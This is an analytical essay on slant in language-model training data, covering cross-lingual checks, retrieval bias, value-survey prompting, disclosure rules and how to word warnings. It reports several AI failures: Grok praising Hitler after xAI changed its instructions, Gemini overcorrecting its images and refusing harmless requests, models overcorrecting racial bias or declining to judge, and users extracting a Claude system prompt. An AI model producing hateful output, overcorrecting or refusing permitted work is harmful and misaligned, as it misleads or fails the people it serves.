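A model can answer the same question in several languages and compare the answers. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, told models to translate a question into another language, answer it there and translate the answer back. They did this with 13 languages and took the most common answer. On facts that Wikipedia covers in many languages, accuracy rose from 55% to 72%. When they instead asked 13 times in the original language and took the most common answer, accuracy reached only 61%, so most of the gain came from changing the language. For 86% of the questions, at least one of the 13 answers was right, though some of those were probably lucky guesses.

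A majority vote can also discard the right answer. On facts with a Wikipedia article in only one language, a method that allowed for a correct minority did slightly better than the vote. Having the model consider where a fact came from before choosing a language raised accuracy on these facts by 15 percentage points, compared with 9 for always going through English.

These tests measured whether models could recall true facts, not whether they could resist a slant. Voting counts each language as an independent source, although text in a dozen languages may be translated from the same news agency report. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that a score for agreement would reward a model for giving the same wrong answer in two languages. Disagreement isn't always an error. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that health systems and expectations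 of treatment differ between countries, so the best answer may differ too, as it does for vaccination schedules.

Developers can train models to answer consistently across languages, but consistency and accuracy don't always improve together. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. The method that most improved consistency did not carry over to free-form answers, and a different method most improved accuracy on familiar kinds of question.

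### Retrieving sources from the other side

If a model's corpus gives only one side of a dispute, a search program can look for the other side's documents. The model may still favour whichever document is in the user's language. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where's Waldo?* using facts that editors had recently added to Wikipedia in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali but that the English articles lacked. They gave eight models both articles and asked about each fact in both languages. The commercial models, including GPT-5.5, usually found the fact whichever language the question was in.

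The researchers wrote a conflicting version of the fact, such as a different date or number, into the English article. All eight models now tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original fact 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in the language of its article than when asked in English. The preference remained when the researchers swapped the two versions. After the swap, GPT-5.5 gave the English article's version 76.5% of the time when asked in English and 20.4% when asked in the other language.

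Further training reduced this gap from about 60 points to under 5 in three small models, but someone had to specify which of the conflicting answers the model should give. In a real dispute, there may be nobody who knows which answer that is. Ki and colleagues suggest that a model that can't resolve a conflict should report it.

Models can also handle documents better when they are in widely used languages. *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on English questions with several relevant documents, translating only the document that the model should cite. Llama 3.3 70B cited the right document 85.9% of the time when it was in English and 67.3% when it was in Arabic or Swahili. Poor machine translation may explain part of the drop. The models also sometimes cited irrelevant English documents.

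*Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) reports that search programs favoured documents in widely used languages, especially English. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, attribute much of this to which languages contained the answers. In their test, English Wikipedia contained 73% of the passages with the right answer, while none of six other languages had more than 1.4%. After they adjusted for this, the programs mainly favoured documents in the language of the question.

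Commercial products differ in which sources they prefer. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) examined the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. For English questions, these often cited American or international institutions. Asking the same questions in the local language raised the share of local sources to 57.5% in Japan and 36.4% in South Korea. By contrast, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots often relied on English sources for news questions in other languages. For questions in Russian, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together received 5.4% of citations, compared with 2.2% for the most cited Russian outlet.

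Users often want sources they can read, and *MLAIRE* (2026) treats a preference for their language as a legitimate part of the request. But for a disputed claim, a model should search in the languages of all the parties and look for primary documents. For example, Thai and Cambodian newspapers give opposing accounts of the dispute over the Preah Vihear temple. A model can confirm from the International Court of Justice's 1962 judgment that the court awarded the temple to Cambodia, although parts of the surrounding border remained in dispute. More newspaper articles would be a poor substitute for the judgment, since Li and colleagues found that supplying state media from all the claimants to a territory lowered accuracy.

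### Answering from another country's standpoint

A prompt can also ask how people in another country would answer. This is mainly useful for questions of value, where the aim is to describe views that the corpus underrepresents. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four models' answers with responses to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and work. They measured the distance, from 0 to 1, between a model's answers and those of a country's respondents on 101 questions.

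Changing only the language of the question did not bring GPT-5.4's answers closer to the respondents' answers. Telling it to answer as if it came from the respondents' country reduced the distance by 0.031. Asking it to predict how someone from that country would answer reduced it by 0.073, from 0.343 to 0.270. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was no better than role-play.

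The improvements were largest on subjects where countries differ obviously, such as religion. Models did worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overstated how much Indians trust them and failed to predict the high trust in China. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians were more optimistic about science than the world average, when they were less optimistic. For Britain, Canada and the United States, Qwen3's ordinary English answers needed little correcting, and the prompt produced predictions that were further from the survey.

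Undercorrection is common too. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) found that naming the country in the prompt brought the later GPT models closer to 71–81% of countries but did not help with the other 19–29%. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that such prompts moved ten models in the intended direction but did not overcome their tendency towards the values of a few countries, including the Netherlands and the United States.

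In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) found that when they named only a country, the models' answers varied much less than those of real people there. A user would see one typical Ghanaian instead of the range of opinion in Ghana. The researchers then gave the models descriptions based on individual respondents' answers to other survey questions, which added information from people in each country that didn't come from the corpus. This reduced the error most for countries that training data underrepresents.

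An accurate prediction of what people believe is also little evidence of whether they are right. A model might correctly predict that most people in a country accept an official account of a massacre, and the account could still be false.

### Changing the training text

A developer can rebalance the corpus by giving some documents more weight. Suppose 900 documents support one view of a war and 100 support another. Counting each of the 100 nine times gives the two views equal weight in training, but adds no new evidence. If all 100 draw on the same two memoirs, half the training weight on this question depends on two people's memories.

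New text can be better than repeated text, but the results are mixed. Von Rad and colleagues found that further pretraining slightly improved factual recall across languages in models trained mainly on one language, but harmed models already trained on many. Models built for a particular region don't necessarily represent it better. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais, a model for Arabic, on respondents from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Asking Jais to predict the respondents' answers moved its answers away from theirs by 0.022, while GPT-5.4's answers moved towards theirs by 0.114. The comparison is uneven because the version of Jais they used has only 8 billion parameters.

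In Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese newspapers, 6,400 articles shifted a small model substantially. A developer who adds text to offset one slant therefore needs to measure the result, because the new text may have a slant of its own.

### Telling a model to ignore race or gender

The simplest correction is to tell the model to disregard a known bias. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023). They asked models whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and changed only the student's race. Without further instruction, their largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than a white one. When they told it not to rely on race and had it reason about how to avoid bias, it became 7 points more likely to admit the Black student.

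If equal treatment is the standard, the correction was more than three times the size it should have been. Ganguli and colleagues note that favouring Black students might be desirable where the law allows it and the aim is to make up for past injustice. But the model was told to make a decision that did not depend on race, and it failed to do so. In its policy summary of the study, Anthropic reported that models could reach equal treatment but did not mention that they could overcorrect.

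The overshoot grew with training on human feedback, which by itself reduced the bias against Black students. With the instruction and the reasoning step, the model reached equal treatment after about 200 training steps, and with further training it favored Black students. An instruction that is the right strength for one version of a model can therefore be too strong for the next.

In hiring, the same kind of instruction sometimes has no effect. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes five models that favoured women when they scored Japanese résumés. Telling them to disregard gender did not reduce the bias, but removing the candidates' names nearly eliminated it. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes models that gave lower scores to candidates who spoke hesitantly. An instruction against bias reduced the gap by about 10.5%, adding a reasoning step brought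 the reduction to 22.5%, and further training brought it to 65.8%.

Some of the biases in hiring may themselves be overcorrections. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that all 22 gender biases it detected in six models favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. Safety training is a plausible cause, but the study did not test this by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. The direction of a bias can also depend on the measure. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but recommended lower pay for the women.

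Wording also matters. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that when job advertisements used inclusive language, most models scored non-White candidates higher than White ones, by up to 2.03 points. When the advertisements used language associated with exclusion, Mistral scored non-White candidates 1.27 points lower.

The best-known overcorrection is that of Google's Gemini chatbot, which drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google suspended the chatbot's ability to generate images of people in February 2024. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior executive at Google, explained that the company had tuned the program to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The program had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Showing a range of people is a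 reasonable response to "draw a doctor", because doctors vary, but it was a mistake to apply the same correction to a group whose actual make-up historians know.

### Extra trust and refusals to judge

Correcting for prejudice can also change whose testimony a model trusts. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, studied this with a game about two urns, one with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. The model had to work out which urn was in use. It saw one chip, and another participant reported the colour of a second. The model then estimated how likely the participant was to tell the truth. The true probability was 80%, but the researchers did not tell the models this. They varied only the description of the participant.

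Claude Opus 5, set to reason at length, put the figure at 91% for participants described as Black and 86% for those described as white. Both figures overstated how far the participants could be trusted, more so for the Black participants. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also set to reason at length, often answered exactly 50%, which treats a report as worthless. It did this for 46% of Black participants and 9% of white ones. Its other answers showed a difference similar to Claude's, averaging 85% for Black participants and 81% for white ones. Across all sessions, however, its average was lower for Black participants, at 69% compared with 78%.

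Some models gave Black sources extra trust, but the pattern varied between models. GPT-5.6 Terra more often declined to judge white participants. Arnold and colleagues attribute the refusals to training that discourages models from using race, but they tested only finished commercial models, so they could not isolate that training's effect.

Two obvious remedies increased refusals. At a lower reasoning setting, warning Luna that reports were not always accurate raised its refusal rate from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white ones. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, Luna declined to judge 63% to 93% of participants, depending on the group. In terms of the discounting formula, it treated reports that might be unreliable as certainly unreliable.

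Feedback worked better. The researchers extended the game to twelve rounds and scored the model's stated trust. After each round, they revealed whether the report had been true, so the model could judge each participant by a record instead of a description. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 2 percentage points in four of the five setups they tested.

### Grok and distrust of the media

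In early July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed the standing instructions for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness the same day.

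It would be easy to blame the posts on the instruction to distrust the media, but xAI did not. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its explanation that an update had accidentally brought back old instructions for 16 hours. The company tested them and blamed three lines, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. They told Grok to:

- speak bluntly and not fear offending people who are politically correct
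- understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply
- reply "just like a human", keep the exchange engaging and not repeat what the post already said

None of these three lines mentions the media. eWeek reports that other instructions told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and to reject mainstream authority or media. xAI ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result, so the tests don't rule out that those instructions contributed. Still, the best available explanation is that Grok imitated hateful posts, which is a different failure from overcorrecting for media bias.

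Blanket distrust doesn't help a model work out how to change its answer, because it doesn't specify which claims are wrong, in which direction or by how much. If the model gives newspapers less weight, it has to rely more on something else, which may be worse. In another incident that month, Willison reports, Grok 4 searched the web for its own surname and found the "MechaHitler" joke. When asked for its opinions, it sometimes searched for Musk's. xAI responded by adding an instruction that answers must come from Grok's independent analysis.

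Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, is a larger attempt to correct a slant. When xAI launched it in October 2025, Musk promised to fix Wikipedia's alleged left-leaning bias. According to PolitiFact, he said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete".

*What did Elon change?* (2025) found that much of Grokipedia's text still came from Wikipedia but that the two cited very different sources. Grokipedia cited sites such as the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars dozens of times. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*, co-written by one of the study's researchers, counts 2.6 million Grokipedia citations to sites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted. That is 6.0% of Grokipedia's citations, twice the share in English Wikipedia.

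Ratings by outside researchers also showed more low-quality sources, which matters because someone who thinks Wikipedia is biased may not accept its editors' list. PolitiFact found that where Grokipedia's text differed from Wikipedia's, the new material often had no citation or added misleading opinions.

Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) describes a comparison of nearly 18,000 pairs of articles. Many Grokipedia articles were close to their Wikipedia counterparts, but a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning. Successfully correcting a left-leaning encyclopedia would move it to the right, so a rightward shift alone doesn't show overcorrection. Grokipedia's weaker sources and unsupported additions are better evidence that the changes went wrong.

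### When to correct, and by how much

A developer should correct for slant only when past errors show both its direction and its approximate size. Suppose a model estimates what percentage of people in various countries hold some belief, and a check against reliable surveys finds its estimates 10 points too high on average. Individual errors typically differ from that average by 5 points. If the developer subtracts *c* points from every estimate, the typical error becomes √((10 − *c*)² + 5²). If the errors had averaged zero, the same subtraction would make the typical error √(*c*² + 5²).

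| Points subtracted | Typical error if estimates average 10 points too high | Typical error if they average neither too high nor too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 20.6 |

Subtracting the average error is best, and subtracting twice as much is no better than making no correction. If the lean is unknown, any correction makes the estimates worse on average, so the developer should only widen the range, as with the ministry's harvest reports.

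The developer should also avoid correcting the same slant twice. Post-training may already have reduced a slant before anyone writes an instruction against it, as it had in Ganguli and colleagues' admissions test. A second team might then add documents from the other side to the search program. Each change could be sensible alone, but together they could overcorrect. It is safer to measure the answers with every existing correction in place and adjust only for the remaining error.

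Finally, the developer needs to check the result against evidence from outside the corpus, such as surveys, court records or later outcomes. The developer should also retest questions that the model answered correctly before the change, because a correction can make those answers worse. Google's image program probably did better than its predecessors when asked to draw a doctor, but comparing a few of its pictures of historical soldiers with photographs from the period would have revealed the new mistake.

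## What a model can know about its corpus, and what it should tell the user

To correct a slant, a developer needs to know its direction and rough size, but a model answering a question usually knows neither. It can't count or search its training corpus, because training adjusts its parameters but doesn't give it a copy of the documents. It can read what its developer has published about the corpus, or examine documents that a search returns.

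### What developers publish

Developers describe a corpus after collecting it, so a model can rarely learn about its own corpus in training. For example, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September and gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for the model's training data. The model would have to look up that document. What it learned about training corpora during its own training describes earlier models, whose data may have been different.

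Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked how much developers disclose about pretraining from one release to the next. They scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 yes-or-no criteria. The 27 open-weight releases, whose developers share the parameters but little of the data or code, averaged 5.2 out of 24. The 14 open-source releases, which give substantial access to the data and code, averaged 16.1.

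| What the developer documented | Open-weight releases (27) | Open-source releases (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| Mix of languages | 2 | 0 |
| Mix of subject domains | 0 | 3 |
| Enough to reproduce the data | 0 | 14 |

Most developers published the size of the corpus, which reveals almost nothing about slant. Very few published the mix of languages, which would at least show where a single government's text could make up a large share. This omission matters less for the open-source models, because outsiders can examine the data and count the languages themselves.

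Islam and Zaman also compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases in the same family. The score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta named the sources of its first Llama model's training text and gave the proportion from each, but its reports on later models had no equivalent list. Llama 3.1 scored higher overall than Llama 2 but lost credit for the mix of languages. The criteria a model meets can also change without changing its score. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, although OLMo 3 met three new criteria and no longer met three old ones.

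A developer may have lost a point because it left the data unchanged and neglected to mention it, so a lost point doesn't mean that it withdrew a document or hid something. The audit also excludes closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models, so it can't show what developers disclose about the models most people use.

### The European Union's public summaries

The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models, including closed ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Developers must name large public datasets and describe the languages, the data they crawled from the web and any text written by other models. They report the amount of text as one of three ranges, the highest being over 10 trillion tokens. The summary covers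 data used in pretraining and post-training, but usually not documents that a model retrieves while answering.

The Commission wanted the summaries to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data are. But to protect trade secrets, it does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's data as multilingual with "strong English coverage". For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists English, Chinese, French and Spanish among the larger languages and Basque, Breton and Korean among the smaller ones. Neither company gives any language's share. A user can learn that Claude Opus 5 was trained on some Korean text, but not whether that text included enough independent reporting to offset a slanted source.

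Names of websites would be more useful, and the form calls for the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content. OpenAI instead lists types of site, such as legal and government resources and "region-specific portals". Anthropic mentions technical documentation, reference sites and addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. The companies could argue that these descriptions are enough, since the Commission's notice also describes this part of the form as a narrative summary.

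A researcher who had the site names could look for known state media outlets. This search would still miss a lot, because most of the copied official wording that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese web text was on other sites, which couldn't be picked out by name.

The obligation to publish a summary of training content began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only five documents to assess, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). Most of the large developers published summaries around the time enforcement began, on 2 August 2026. A few days later, the AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group in Dublin, had found 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public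 summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those that used Common Crawl didn't say which version.

The AI Accountability Lab's running count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and the lab believes another 46 models need one. The list of missing summaries is preliminary, because related models can sometimes share one. The lab also grades summaries on how clear and usable they are. GPT-6 Astra's has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's has a C and a D+. The summary for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, has an A and an A+.

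Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The Office can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and had contacted developers who had published no summary. So far, enforcement has therefore concerned copyright more than slant.

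California has a similar law. Orr argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) that such laws won't make developers accountable as long as the practices, standards and reasons behind their datasets stay hidden. A list of websites, for instance, doesn't show which pages a quality filter discarded, or why.

### Asking a model about itself

If the documentation is thin, a user might ask the model whether its corpus was slanted. Some experiments make this look promising. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two options, without describing it. The models could then describe the behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that a model trained to write code with security holes could state, "The code I write is insecure".

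A model might give such answers by observing its own behaviour or by guessing what language models in general are like. To separate the two, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour and trained other models on the same records of that behaviour. The first models predicted themselves better than the other models predicted them, which suggests that they had some information about themselves that the records did not contain.

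Models in ordinary use seem to do much worse. Language models behave alike in many ways, so a model can seem to know itself by describing a typical model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) therefore scores models' self-descriptions on the ways each model differs from the typical one. By this measure, deployed models lacked self-knowledge, and their descriptions of themselves were generic. The study leaves open whether they could acquire it, since nothing in their usual training rewards an accurate self-description.

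Models are better at recognising which questions they can answer. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can do this with a separate mechanism that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, without examining how it reached an answer. Familiarity is also a poor guide to slant, because a claim that a government repeated many times will be very familiar.

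Even an accurate report of a tendency would not reveal what the corpus contained. Suppose a model correctly reports that it describes a government favourably. It might have learned this from state newspapers, from citizens who sincerely approve of the government, or from post-training that made it polite about everyone. These histories could produce the same behaviour, and so the same self-report. Betley and colleagues also gave each model a narrow set of examples that all showed the same tendency, whereas a pretraining corpus contains trillions of tokens of often contradictory text on many subjects.

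Because Olmo 3's training data is public, a researcher could test how accurately the model can describe it. The researcher would ask Olmo 3 what share of its documents on some subject came from government sites, then count them. The researcher would also ask a different model the same question about Olmo 3's data. If the other model's estimate were as accurate, Olmo 3 would probably be drawing on general knowledge of the web. Until a model passes a test like this, a statement such as "my training data on this subject was mostly Western" is a guess, though it may be a reasonable one.

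### Tracing an answer to documents

Software can search a model's training corpus even though the model can't. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes a few seconds to compare an answer with the trillions of tokens its Olmo models were trained on. It finds stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps the longest and most unusual ones. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by how closely they relate to the whole answer.

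Suppose a model writes that a dam "withstood every test with honour", and OLMoTrace finds that phrase on ten pages that all reprint one ministry statement. This gives the user a useful clue about where the wording came from, but the ten pages count as only one source. The tool's developers also caution that a match is neither a citation nor proof that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the claim elsewhere and the phrase from an unrelated article.

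Searches for exact wording also miss documents that make the same claim in other words. *LMEnt* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by labelling each mention of a person, place or other entity in a training corpus, so a researcher can find passages about a particular dam however they are worded. Someone still has to read the passages to see which ones make the claim. *LMEnt* also includes models trained on the labelled corpus.

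Researchers can also use *influence functions* to estimate which training documents affected an answer. These functions estimate how much the answer's probability would change if one document counted slightly more in training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied them in 2023 to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The calculation takes a lot of compute and relies on approximations. Influence is also usually spread over many documents, so removing the most influential one may change the answer very little.

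Only people with access to the corpus can use these tools. For a closed model, that means the developer, who could run a trace and publish the result without releasing the corpus. Users can still ask a model with retrieval to find the origin of a claim on the open web, which is often more useful. A reader deciding whether to believe the ministry needs to know what its statement was based on, whether or not the model trained on it.

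### A general disclaimer and a specific one

Suppose someone who is thinking of buying a house asks a model whether the new dam upstream is safe. The model searches and finds forty articles that call it safe. It could answer yes and add a general disclaimer:

> My training data may contain biases. Please verify important information.

Or it could explain the problem with this particular answer:

> The forty reports I found that call the dam safe all repeat one statement from the ministry that built it. Engineers there can lose their jobs for objecting, and I found no outside inspection. The dam is probably safe, but I wouldn't buy a house below it on this evidence. You could ask for the full inspection report and have an independent engineer read it.

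The general disclaimer is true, but it would appear whether or not an answer was slanted, even below the answer to 17 × 24. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it gives the buyer no reason to doubt this answer more than any other. The specific disclaimer identifies the claim, the likely direction of the error and a way to check it. It makes no claim about the training corpus, which the model can't inspect. Without retrieval, the model could still point out that engineers and newspapers in that country are punished for criticising such projects, and that it can't trace the claim to its source.

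A model can decide whether to include such a warning by asking whether it would change the reader's confidence or next step. Suppose the buyer will go ahead only if they are at least 90% sure the dam is safe. An unqualified answer might leave them 95% sure. If the warning lowers that to 70%, they will look for another opinion or another house. Someone who asks how tall the dam is needs no warning, even if the figure comes from the same ministry, because outsiders can measure the height and the ministry has little to gain by misstating it.

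Whether a model should warn the user about possible bias depends on the stakes as well as on confidence. A warning that lowers a reader's confidence from 95% to 87% would stop a buyer from going ahead but make no difference to someone writing a pub quiz. When the model doesn't know why the user is asking, it can express the doubt in a short phrase, such as "according to the ministry that built it", which gives the quiz writer only a few extra words to read.

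### How readers respond to warnings

Experiments suggest that wording affects whether readers act on a warning. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

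General warnings can make people doubt accurate information. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) found that a general warning about misleading articles slightly lowered belief in false headlines but also lowered belief in true ones. Labels on individual false headlines worked better, and "Rated false" reduced belief more than the vaguer "Disputed".

People who are told about a bias may not correct for it properly. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by asking people to estimate how much money was in jars of coins they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high. Some estimators were told that their adviser would earn more from high estimates.

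When the incentive stayed secret, the advisers' suggestions averaged about $20 and the estimates about $17. With disclosure, the suggestions rose to about $24 and the estimates to about $18. People discounted the advice more once they knew about the incentive, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and that some exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

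A language model earns no commission, so the advisers' behaviour may not carry over to it, though developers might feel less need to fix a slant once a disclaimer is in place. The listeners' mistake seems more likely to carry over. They knew which way the advice was biased but not how much to correct for it. A model that has grounds for a correction should therefore make it and explain it. For the ministry that exaggerated its harvests, "about 8 million tonnes, lower than the official 10 million because earlier reports were inflated" is more useful than "10 million tonnes, but official figures may be biased".

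The risk that readers will learn to ignore constant caveats is a good reason to drop the general disclaimer and keep the specific warnings few. Doctors' responses to drug-safety alerts are good evidence of this risk. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts on their computers. But in a study published the same year, Shah and colleagues let only the more serious alerts interrupt doctors' work and showed the rest less prominently. Doctors accepted 67% of the alerts that interrupted them.

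Giving fewer warnings also carries a risk, because people may put more trust in whatever has no warning. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false headlines carried a warning, people were more likely to believe the false headlines without one. A user who has seen a model flag slanted sources may likewise assume that an unflagged answer is sound. A developer can measure this risk by checking unflagged answers against a source outside the corpus and counting how many are wrong because of slant. If many are, the model needs to detect slant better, since adding a disclaimer to every answer would bring back the problem of too many warnings. None of these experiments tested warnings about a slanted training corpus, so predicting how readers would respond to those is partly guesswork.

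### OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version), which describes how the company's models should behave, contains nearly the same test as the one above. It says a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and should take more care when the stakes are high. It ranks answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. A model that hedges everything would therefore do worse than one that hedges only where it might be mistaken.

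In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude, as a matter of honesty, to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and counts a false impression created by selective framing as a kind of deception. By that standard, reporting forty articles as forty confirmations would be misleading even if every sentence were true. The constitution is more explicit than the Model Spec about how an accurate answer can still deceive, but less explicit about when a doubt is worth mentioning.

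The Model Spec tells the model to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and not to give undue weight to views without evidence. The constitution asks Claude to follow the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with experts. An earlier version, which users extracted from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, said that Claude's confidence should rest on evidence and sound reasoning even if that conflicted with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Such guidance lets a model doubt the ministry's statement about the dam, but a model with a slanted corpus may misjudge which official claims deserve doubt.

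Both documents reject false balance on questions the evidence has settled. On moral questions, the Model Spec generally has the model describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side, except for clear violations of fundamental human rights. The constitution asks Claude not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but lets it acknowledge that it has a view while declining to share it. That acknowledgement could help a user by signalling that the answer may lean one way.

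The Model Spec also allows for regional differences in which subjects are controversial and which views seem reasonable, though it does not allow changing the facts to suit a region. This is sensible for a question about family duties, but where the government controls the press, the range of views that seem reasonable may be the government's doing, and a model that adopts it would pass on the slant. The constitution has a similar weakness, because it reserves Claude's reticence mainly for questions on which informed people disagree, and censorship can remove that disagreement from the text a model learns from.

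Neither document gives a procedure for estimating slant in a corpus, but the constitution acknowledges that training could leave Claude with mistaken beliefs it isn't aware of. This is one of Anthropic's reasons for asking Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it.

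## Telling a fair challenge from one made in bad faith

A user who replies "your training data are biased" may be pointing out a real mistake, or may be making a *bad-faith challenge*, in which they allege bias to dismiss unwelcome evidence rather than to find out what is true.

A model can seldom tell a challenger's motive, because a propagandist and a student who has just read about state media can type the same sentence. It can more easily judge the challenge's content. A blanket challenge applies to everything the model learned, while a *specified challenge* includes a particular claim, the direction its sources lean, and evidence of that lean.

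Detail doesn't show that a challenge is made in good faith, and blanket challenges are often sincere. The British writer David Irving cited German archives in support of his claims about Hitler, and sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a Holocaust denier. For the trial, in 2000, the historian Richard Evans checked Irving's footnotes against the documents and found that he had repeatedly misrepresented them. The judge concluded that Irving had done so deliberately, partly because the errors consistently favoured Hitler. Establishing his motive required checking many claims, whereas a model usually has only one conversation to go on.

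Judging a challenge by its content is also safer than guessing at the user's motives. Someone arguing in bad faith gains little from an accurate answer, but a model that treats an honest user as a liar may miss a correction it needs.

### Four questions

A model can ask four things about a challenge:

1. Which claim does it dispute?
2. In which direction do the sources supposedly lean?
3. What evidence is there that they do?
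4. What still supports the claim if the model sets those sources aside?

The direction of the alleged bias matters because only a lean towards the claim is a reason to doubt it. Evidence of that bias has to go beyond the fact that the model learned the claim from its corpus. If the user leaves any of this out, the model can ask for it or search for it. The evidence that remains then determines how far the model's confidence should fall. Often the model can accept that its corpus is biased and still keep the claim.

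### A charge of foreign propaganda

Suppose a user asks how many Jews the Nazis killed, and the model says about six million. The user replies that this is Allied propaganda and that a model trained mostly on English text would naturally repeat it.

The claim and the alleged direction of the bias are clear, and there is some evidence of slant. In 1917 British newspapers reported that Germany was boiling down its dead soldiers for fat, and the British government accepted in 1925 that the story was false. Soviet investigators claimed that four million people died at Auschwitz, while historians now put the number at about 1.1 million. The model can therefore set aside everything the Allied governments said and check what evidence remains.

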